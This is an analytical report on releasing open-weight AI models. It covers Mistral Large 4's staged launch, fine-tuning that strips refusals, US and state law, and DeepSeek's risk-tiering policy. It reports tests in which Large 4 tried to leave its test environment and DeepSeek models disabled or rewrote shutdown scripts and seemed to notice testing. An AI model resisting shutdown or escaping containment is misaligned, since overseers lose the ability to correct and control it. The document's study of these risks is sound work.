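Mistral, a Paris company that has signed the whole Code of Practice, released Mistral Large 4 through a public API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Between those dates, it monitored how customers used the model and gave selected outsiders a version with fewer restrictions. The model, nicknamed Le Chonk, is Mistral's largest, with about a trillion parameters, and accepts text and images.

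Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) lists the October preview with open weights "coming soon". The company's launch post, reproduced in Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026), promised the weights by the end of the month. It said that until then, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would test the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, and Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China* gave the date as 27 October. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

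Mistral had therefore promised, before the outside testers finished, to release the weights in a particular month. It did not say what test result would make it delay the release past that month or withhold the weights.

### What each stage could reveal

An API preview lets a developer see what people ask for and whether the model's refusals hold up. Mistral says it monitored cybersecurity-related use in its live traffic. It saw the model refuse to carry out black-box attacks (attacks made without inside knowledge of the target) on live systems, but it also saw "a potential for uplift to conduct real attacks". The company did not say how large the uplift might be or what kind of use had revealed it.

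Monitoring of this kind probably misses the most serious attackers. Anyone planning an attack had a good reason to avoid the API, since Mistral had announced that it would soon release the weights, and they could then run the model unmonitored on their own machines. Ordinary API traffic also comes from people using the model with its safeguards on, so it shows little about what an altered copy could do.

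Partners could learn more about the model's capabilities from their version because it refused fewer requests. How much more depends on what Mistral meant by reduced moderation. If Mistral only switched off the filters around the model, the trained refusals were still there, but if it also trained the refusals out, the partners had something close to a refusal-suppressed variant. "Expanded cyber capabilities" could mean extra training or just permission to do more. Mistral described the partners' version as the same model, which suggests permission.

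Mistral says it worked with security vendors to test how well the model reproduces and patches vulnerabilities. The vendors had their own reasons for testing this, since they would want to use the model for those tasks. Attackers also need to reproduce vulnerabilities, so the results would have been relevant to misuse. Mistral's announcements don't include scores from these tests or explain how the vendors ran them. news.at adds that, according to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA is testing the cyber capabilities of open and closed models, but this doesn't establish that ENISA examined Large 4 before the weights came out.

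Early access can also give defenders a head start. Three weeks is enough time to search important software for flaws and fix some of them before attackers can download the same model. Mistral doesn't report whether any partner did this.

One test result did become public. According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and prevented it. Mistral could do so because it controlled the machines, whereas people who download the weights have to contain the model themselves.

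### What changed before the weights came out

Mistral spent the same three weeks making the model more capable. The reinforcement learning run behind the preview was still running on 6 October, and the company later credited the additional training with "massive improvements in coding and defensive cybersecurity". CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that testing with governments and corporate users also helped improve performance. Because part of the interval went to product development, its length does not measure how much safety work Mistral did.

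The changes that Mistral reports have different effects on someone who downloads the model:

| Change | Evidence | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose from 28.3% to 41% | Makes them more capable |
| Resistance to attacks on AI agents | Share of attacks resisted rose from 93.3% to 97.1% | Protects the person running the model, but doesn't restrain that person |
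| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | 96.6% at release, with no figure given for the preview | Lasts until someone trains it out |
| Guardrail changes after monitoring | Still under way at release | None if Mistral made them only on its API |

Only the guardrail changes are a direct response to what Mistral saw during the preview. news.at describes these changes as finished, but Mistral was still making them when it published the weights. It wrote in the text on Releasebot that it was modifying the guardrails and would continue to update them "in the months to come".

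It also isn't clear whether those guardrails are in the API or in the weights. According to iXBT's report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned that the API's safeguards do not automatically carry over to self-hosted copies, and that teams running the model have to build their own. A stronger API filter would therefore not stop attackers who run the weights themselves. If Mistral instead trains better refusals into a later version, people can keep using the October one.

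The extra training also means that the partners may not have tested the model that Mistral published. They received access to a preview, and the public weights belong to a version with up to three more weeks of training. According to Releasebot, the API switched to the new version's reasoning settings on 28 October, so the public probably had about a day with the finished model before anyone could download it. Mistral doesn't say whether its partners received updated versions along the way or repeated their tests at the end. If they didn't repeat them on the final version, their findings would apply to a weaker model, and Mistral's own scores suggest that the difference was substantial, at least in coding.

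### The refusal rate

The 96.6 percent figure is an average across malicious cyber requests, and Mistral says it is the highest it has measured among open models. iXBT links the figure to three public sets of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), and Mistral said in its launch post that it used the cyber prompts from these sets. The figure therefore covers only one kind of misuse, although some press reports present it as a rate for harmful requests in general.

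Training models to refuse is a fairly recent priority for Mistral. It described its earlier open models as "not tuned for safety" in their documentation, *Model weights*, because it wanted users to set up their own moderation.

The new refusals are useful against people who download the model and don't alter it. Even then, at a refusal rate of 96.6 percent, about one malicious request in 30 gets through, and on a private server nobody will notice someone rephrasing a request until it works.

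The refusal rate is almost useless for predicting how a fine-tuned copy will behave, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Suppose one model refuses 97 percent of malicious requests and another refuses 50 percent. Once an attacker has suppressed the refusals in both, they will answer nearly everything, and the more dangerous model will be the one with more hacking knowledge, which could easily be the one that used to refuse more.

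Mistral Large 4 scored 82 percent in the preview on a test that requires a model to trigger a real flaw in open-source code and then fix it. This was the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero, which Mistral attributes to their refusing the task rather than to a lack of skill. If someone published the weights of either model, its score would be a very poor guide to what attackers could do with it.

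### The cyber scores

The capability scores are more informative than the refusal rate. At release, Large 4 scored 51 percent on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in code, reproduce them, and patch them without breaking anything. The preview solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Mistral says the model performs legitimate defensive tasks without unnecessary refusals, so refusals probably didn't lower these scores by much, and suppressing refusals might not raise them much.

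The scores are still hard to convert into an estimate of danger. The Cyber Index gives credit for patching, which attackers don't need, and doesn't measure whether a model can move through a company's network unnoticed. Mistral did not set a score above which it would have withheld the weights.

The scores are also for the model as shipped, and further training could raise them. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, its scores barely changed, which was some reassurance that attackers would gain little from doing the same. Mistral, by contrast, says its gains from reinforcement learning continue to accelerate "with no signs of saturation", and it advertises Forge, its customisation service, as a way for security teams to adapt Large 4 with their own data.

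Training the model on Mistral's scale would be expensive for an attacker. Mistral said in its launch post that it used about 3,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning. Three weeks on that many GPUs comes to about 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.5 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but it is within the multimillion-dollar budget that OpenAI's researchers assumed for their hypothetical attacker. The attacker would also need training tasks and software as good as Mistral's, but could train the model mainly for hacking, whereas Mistral was also training it for finance, web browsing and office work.

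A worst-case fine-tuning test would measure how much such an attacker could gain, but neither of Mistral's two announcements reports one. They also include no results for a refusal-suppressed variant and no tests of help with biological or chemical weapons, even though Mistral promotes the model as a research assistant that can write chemistry simulations. Mistral may have run such tests without publishing them. It said at release that a full technical report was coming soon.

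### The argument from defence

Mistral defends publishing a model this good at cybersecurity by arguing that the restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders more than attackers. Before fixing a flaw, defenders often have to prove it is real by triggering it, and closed models block some of this work because it looks like an attack. Meanwhile, Mistral says attackers jailbreak the same models. A defender who depends on someone else's API can also lose access in the middle of an incident. With open weights, an organisation can run the model on its own servers, under its own policies.

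Evidence supports parts of this. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models when closed ones blocked its investigation of the July break-in. iXBT reports that the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026. European companies that had relied on those models would have had reason to want one that nobody could switch off.

But attackers receive the same weights, so a model that can reproduce a vulnerability for a defender can also do it for a criminal, who doesn't need to produce a patch afterwards. Stock acknowledged to reporters that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA. He also said he was not comfortable living in a world without open weights.

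Mistral's point about jailbreaks helps its case less than it may seem to. Publishing Large 4 adds less danger if attackers can already get what they want from closed models. But the provider of a closed model can fix a jailbreak and ban the people who used it, while someone with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on things Mistral has not measured, such as how quickly organisations install patches once a model has found the flaws. Large security vendors can act within days. A hospital running old software may take months, and being able to download Large 4 does not protect it in the meantime. The cost of running the model probably favours organised groups on both sides, since news.at reports that every example in the model card uses eight graphics processors.

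Mistral could also have argued, as Thinking Machines did, that people can already download equally dangerous models. Its launch post makes that argument difficult, because it called Large 4 state of the art among open models in cybersecurity. But the post claimed a wide lead on the Cyber Index only over models developed outside China, so Chinese models may have been close to Large 4 or ahead of it on that index. If so, the release added less to the capabilities already available than the state-of-the-art claim implies.

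### The version Mistral did not publish

Mistral has kept back a variant of Large 4 optimised for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability assessment and red-teaming. Partners such as Orange Cyberdefense can use a preview after rigorous vetting. Their contracts allow them to use it only in controlled environments, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

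These restrictions show that Mistral considers some versions of the model too risky to give to everyone. They also weaken the argument that defenders need open weights, because Mistral is serving defenders through vetted access. Mistral would presumably answer that vetted access reaches only a few organisations and that the provider can withdraw it at any time.

Keeping the variant private protects the work that went into specialising it, but the model it was built from, Large 4, is public. Mistral's licence allows anyone to fine-tune Large 4, and an attacker would ignore a licence anyway. How hard it would be to turn the public model into something like the private one depends on how much special data and effort the variant took, which Mistral has not disclosed. Because Mistral itself adapted the variant for offensive testing, the variant's scores would be the nearest available substitute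 for a worst-case fine-tuning result in cybersecurity.

### Systemic risk and the Model Report

Mistral does not state in its documents whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act, according to news.at. If the model does not, Mistral did not have to write a Model Report.

Large 4 could quite plausibly be over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the published figures don't settle the question. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. Large 4 has about 50 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. In its announcements, Mistral doesn't give the number of tokens, but it says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. At typical efficiency, these could perform 10²⁵ operations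 in a month or two.

Neither announcement mentions or summarizes a Model Report, but Mistral may still have written one, since such reports often stay confidential. If Large 4 has systemic risk, the report was probably due when the API opened on 6 October, and Mistral would have had to explain to the AI Office why it considered the risk from modified copies acceptable.

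## United States law and policy on releasing weights

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. President Trump has since replaced much of Biden's AI policy, but as of early December 2026 a developer still doesn't need federal approval to publish weights.

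### How NTIA used marginal risk

Biden's order covered models that perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons, and models that could easily be modified to do so. A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The definition therefore took into account what a model could do after modification, which developers test with worst-case fine-tuning. It excluded models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, although NTIA acknowledged that better training could let smaller models match larger ones.

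NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them private.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines later relied on comparisons like the one in NTIA's third condition, under which a second model as dangerous as the first adds very little risk. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to release an unsafe open model. This warning is hard to reconcile with the third condition.

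NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government develop indicators of risk, compare them with thresholds, and restrict some future models if the risks of publishing their weights sufficiently outweighed the benefits. The government could then ban distribution, control exports or require staged release. One indicator would be what the best closed models can do, since open models tend to match them within months or years. NTIA also called for criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights are released, and for the test results to be published as far as possible.

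The weakness of this plan is that evidence for restricting a model might come only after its release, because most research, as NTIA noted, examines models that are already public. A worst-case fine-tuning test before release would avoid this problem, but only if the government saw the result. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

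### Federal policy since 2024

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own order on advanced AI, which deals mainly with cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly disclaims any intent to require licensing or preclearance for developing or publishing a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners.

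Federal officials can still put heavy pressure on a company. That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Both companies could restrict access because they hosted the models, and they could not have done so if they had already published the weights.

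The government chose to review open-weight models less carefully than hosted ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House told AI companies on 4 August that its voluntary testing programme would exempt American open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too. Both reports rely on people familiar with the meeting, because the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

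The White House's AI review programme is for closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media. Open models lagged in cyber capabilities, which helps explain the exemption. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that in July even Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. The administration also wanted to support American open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process.

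Xinhua reports that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities advance sharply. But that review will come too late for a model that makes such an advance if its weights are already public. Mistral Large 4 came out less than three months after the meeting, and Mistral called it state of the art among open models in cybersecurity.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that included internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor could ask a company such as OpenAI or Meta for its worst-case fine-tuning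 results before the company publishes a model's weights. Most of the Chinese companies that publish leading open models would be unaffected.

The government has been stricter about chips than about weights. A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule could make it harder for these companies to train new open-weight models, but it does not regulate the publication of models they have already trained. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

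### Federal tests of open-weight models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. It can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only after the model is published. This is useful for testing models from Chinese developers who have no reason to cooperate.

According to *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026. Each came out weeks or months after the model's release, and after the technical analysis was complete. Remler wants the department to publish its assessments within 72 hours of a release. That would help companies decide whether to use a model and give defenders some warning, but it would be too late to influence the developer's decision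 to release the model.

Remler also argues for measuring what Chinese models can do in absolute terms instead of how far they trail American ones. He cites a finding that AI agents based on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason to be careful about using those agents, but it is little help in estimating what an attacker could do with a copy of a DeepSeek model trained for hacking or biology.

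No CAISI test is publicly known to have led the government to restrict an open-weight model. In July, the White House favoured bans on particular Chinese models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. Some in the industry expected the government to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, over claims that they had copied capabilities from American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so by mid-October. Because such a listing would have been a response to alleged copying, it would not have shown that a dangerous test result can stop a release.

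### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The prospect of restrictions led to a public dispute. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), urging policymakers to support open weights. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI joined after the launch but Anthropic did not sign.

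The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use and that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a blog post days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". According to The Straits Times, he wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models, so the August exemption was a setback for him.

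Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in, which gives some support to the letter's argument about defence. But this shows that defenders benefit from having some capable open models, not that every new model is safe to publish. Amodei's doubt about safeguards is also reasonable, because people can easily remove refusals from downloaded weights. Outside researchers do learn from open models how safeguards fail, though.

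A government could require tests without prohibiting open weights in general, so the two positions are partly compatible. They conflict when a particular model gets a bad result. Blocking publication would prohibit open weights for that model, but a mandatory review would have little purpose if the government had to let the developer publish anyway.

Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones put pressure on its prices. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

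### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more of developers than any federal rule on open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 covers the release of open weights, because it treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy. A large developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of those assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

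California's SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to test modified copies of their models, and the state can't stop a release because of a bad result. But a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promises worst-case fine-tuning in its framework and then skips it could be breaking the law, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

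The law also limits one kind of marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can discount information found in a textbook, but this exclusion doesn't let it discount what another company's open-weight model would provide. Thinking Machines' case for Inkling depended mainly on comparing it with other open-weight models.

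New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked the publication of weights. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The act now uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, covers open weights, and requires developers to publish a safety framework. Like California's law, it doesn't specifically require tests of modified copies. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

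The computing threshold leaves out many open-weight models. By the same rule of thumb as for the EU threshold, Mistral Large 4 would need about 330 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations. It was probably trained on far fewer, so neither law is likely to cover it, even though its developer promotes its ability to find and reproduce software flaws.

### Bills that could stop a release

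Congress could replace or strengthen these state rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, there were three other serious proposals, which would all let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

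| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer would need approval first |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would suit open weights best in one respect, because its evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, even internally. They could train a copy of the model to be dangerous while the company still had time to change the original. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, and developers could publish several generations of models in that time, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

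Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but MeriTalk reports that it could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This exception is reasonable for hosted models, because the government could still ask the company to restrict them later, but a late review of an open-weight model could lead to a release that can't be reversed.

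The AI Kill Switch Act would do even less about open weights. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which they can't do with copies on other people's machines. It would also apply only to operators that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and a developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much from them. The China FIREWALL Act does target open weights, but only by keeping Chinese models off government devices and out of software that agencies buy.

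Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a binding law. But Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and in early December only one of the three main proposals, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican sponsor.

A law that blocks publication could also be challenged in court. Some commenters on NTIA's report argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that the question remains unsettled and argues that Congress should build free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

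## DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek has not signed the EU Code of Practice, and the White House has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary tests. The company therefore decides whether to publish a model's weights largely by its own rules. It set these out on 3 December 2026 in the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, a 12-page document on its website. The Russian news site aif.ru reports that this was the first time DeepSeek had formally reserved the right to withhold models it considers too risky.

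This was a big change from a year earlier. In December 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without any apparent safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The company may have been testing privately. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a newspaper report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for severe risks but published no results.

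### Four risks and two ways to release a model

The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The list is close to the EU Code's but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

DeepSeek plans to evaluate what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the company separates the first two because a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that has both.

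DeepSeek offers models through its website and API and publishes weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. Under the policy, it assesses the two channels separately, so approval for the API does not authorise publishing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes the company's view that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

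### The three levels

DeepSeek decides how much scrutiny a model needs by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model at the time and the leading closed models available through an API, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It makes the comparison separately in each of the four areas, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still get a high level of scrutiny in one of them.

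The Chinese technology site IT之家 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* report these terms for each level:

| Level | Capability in the area | Analysis | Committee approval for weights | Terms for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment | Not required | Allowed once the model passes |
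| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, with strict measures to reduce risk | Required | DeepSeek must test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | Required | Forbidden unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin |

Reports differ on which models must undergo the test without guardrails. IT之家 lists it only under L2, but 刘 writes that every model DeepSeek proposes to publish must undergo it in all four areas. 刘's version makes more sense, because L3 models would otherwise face one fewer test than L2 models.

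An L1 model can also be dangerous, because L1 means only that people can already download something more capable in that area. The protection at L1 therefore comes from the "applicable" safety assessment. The reports don't explain what that assessment contains or what result would cause a model to fail.

Some foreign reports make the L3 rule sound optional. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, for example, writes that DeepSeek "may" end an open-weight release if it finds no margin. The Chinese reports from IT之家 and 凤凰网科技 both use the firmer 不得 ("must not").

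### Red lines and the safety margin

A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek would consider unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, the company estimates the risk that remains after it applies its safeguards and checks how far below the red line it falls. For L3 weights, DeepSeek has to find this safety margin sufficient and record the finding internally.

The reports mention no such record for L2. Presumably an L2 model qualifies if its residual risk is acceptable and the committee agrees, while an L3 model also needs room for error. This distinction is sensible because if a model is no better than the strongest closed ones, DeepSeek can learn something from how people have used those. A more capable model could do things that nobody has yet been able to observe.

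DeepSeek took its categories of red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. OpenAI's High threshold also depends on judgement. The reports on DeepSeek give no test score that corresponds to a red line and no minimum size for the margin, so two careful committees with the same results could disagree about whether to publish.

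### A model that is L3 only in cybersecurity

The Russian business site Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek's strictest terms for publishing weights apply if a model reaches the frontier in even one area. Suppose a model is weaker than the best open-weight models in biology and chemistry, manipulation, and loss of control (L1 in each), but matches the best closed models at hacking (L3). By that rule, the strictest terms would apply because of its hacking ability alone.

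DeepSeek would then carry out a red-line analysis of the cyber risk for each channel. The reports don't describe a numerical scale, but to use invented numbers, the red line might be at 60 points of risk, and DeepSeek might want a margin of at least 15 points before it publishes weights.

1. **API access.** DeepSeek can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. It estimates the residual risk at 30, which is well below the red line, and launches the model on its API.
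2. **Open weights.** Filters and bans do nothing about copies on other people's machines. Without them, DeepSeek estimates the residual risk at 52. This is still below the red line, but the margin is only 8 points, so DeepSeek must not publish the weights.

Customers could then use the model on DeepSeek's servers, but could not download it. DeepSeek could keep that arrangement or try again with an altered model. 凤凰网科技 reports that when a risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability.

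A version that never learned advanced hacking would be a safer open-weight substitute than one DeepSeek had trained to suppress the skill, because an attacker might be able to restore a suppressed skill.

The company could also wait, because the same model might fall to L2 in cybersecurity if other developers released much stronger closed models.

### What the test without guardrails leaves out

The guardrails are the filters and other protections that run on DeepSeek's servers. According to Exame, the aim is to test a model under conditions closer to what someone with the model's files could reproduce.

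Turning the filters off can change a model's behavior substantially. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so in 40 percent of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them. Tests of the filtered service alone would have greatly underestimated how often a downloaded copy would do this.

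Testing the model without these filters shows what people get if they download the weights and leave them unchanged. It doesn't show the worst case, because the model still has the refusals DeepSeek trained into it and has had no extra training in hacking or biology.

None of the reports describes a test in which DeepSeek trains a copy to be dangerous or even suppresses the model's refusals. The company may do either without having announced it, since its evaluations of capability and safeguards could both include fine-tuning. On the public evidence, the policy requires only the removal of service-level filters. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI is stricter because it makes full release depend on the maliciously fine-tuned versions too.

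Fine-tuning could change a model's level as well as its margin. In another invented example, the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70:

| Version of DeepSeek's model | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Service filters off, trained refusals intact | 40 | L1 |
| Refusals suppressed | 55 | L2 |
| Trained further in hacking | 72 | L3 |

If DeepSeek relied on the first score, it could publish the weights without asking its committee. If it relied on the third, it would first have to document a safety margin. For a fair comparison, DeepSeek would have to alter the other open-weight model in the same way, but it can't do this with a closed model.

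The gap between these versions may be smaller in practice, as it was for gpt-oss in hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored far below Inkling on refusing harmful requests in Thinking Machines' comparison. For such a model, testing without filters may give results fairly close to testing with refusals suppressed. As DeepSeek gets better at training its models to refuse, it will learn less from testing without filters about what an attacker could do.

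DeepSeek considers what a model tends to do, which raises a similar problem. A low tendency to deceive or to help with attacks is a good reason to trust a hosted model, because DeepSeek controls the version that people use. But someone who downloads the weights can train the model to do either. If DeepSeek counts good behaviour towards the safety margin for open weights, it will overestimate the margin against anyone willing to modify the model.

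Worst-case fine-tuning is less relevant to loss of control, because few people want a model that resists being shut down, whereas attackers do want one that helps with hacking. The more common danger is that ordinary users will download the model, give it a long task and find that it won't stop. Testing the model in its published form is a reasonable way to estimate that risk.

Whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 allows itself to be shut down depends on what users tell it. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of the model in October through DeepSeek's public API. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed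 to recognise that it was being tested.

### How DeepSeek determines the frontier

The reports don't list the benchmarks that DeepSeek uses to compare models, or explain who picks the reference model in each area. The choice may be obvious in some areas and disputed in others. For instance, Mistral Large 4 might be the right reference in cybersecurity but not in biology.

Closed models are especially hard to use as a reference because they refuse so many requests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on Mistral's test of software flaws, and if DeepSeek treated those scores as the global frontier, almost any competent model would be L3. OpenAI avoided this problem when it compared gpt-oss with o3 because it owned o3 and could suppress its refusals.

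Developers also withhold some of their strongest systems from the public or offer them only to selected partners. If DeepSeek's reference is the best model that anyone can reach through an API, it will be weaker than the best model in existence. Both errors would make DeepSeek too cautious, because it would place models in L3 that are really below the frontier. Refusals in DeepSeek's own model have the opposite effect, but these opposing effects won't reliably cancel out.

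If DeepSeek published the reference models, the benchmarks and the scores for each release, outsiders could check whether it had assigned the right level, even if they disagreed about where the red line should be.

### What binds the company

每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek describes its policy on managing systemic AI risk as an internal framework. A new AI ethics committee oversees and carries out the policy. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. The committee can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary.

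The committee that decides whether DeepSeek publishes its models includes people who build and sell them. They bring knowledge the committee needs, but they may also want the launch to go ahead. The EU Code separates risk oversight from risk management, whereas DeepSeek has given both jobs to one body. The reports mention no outside voting member and no regulator whose approval is required.

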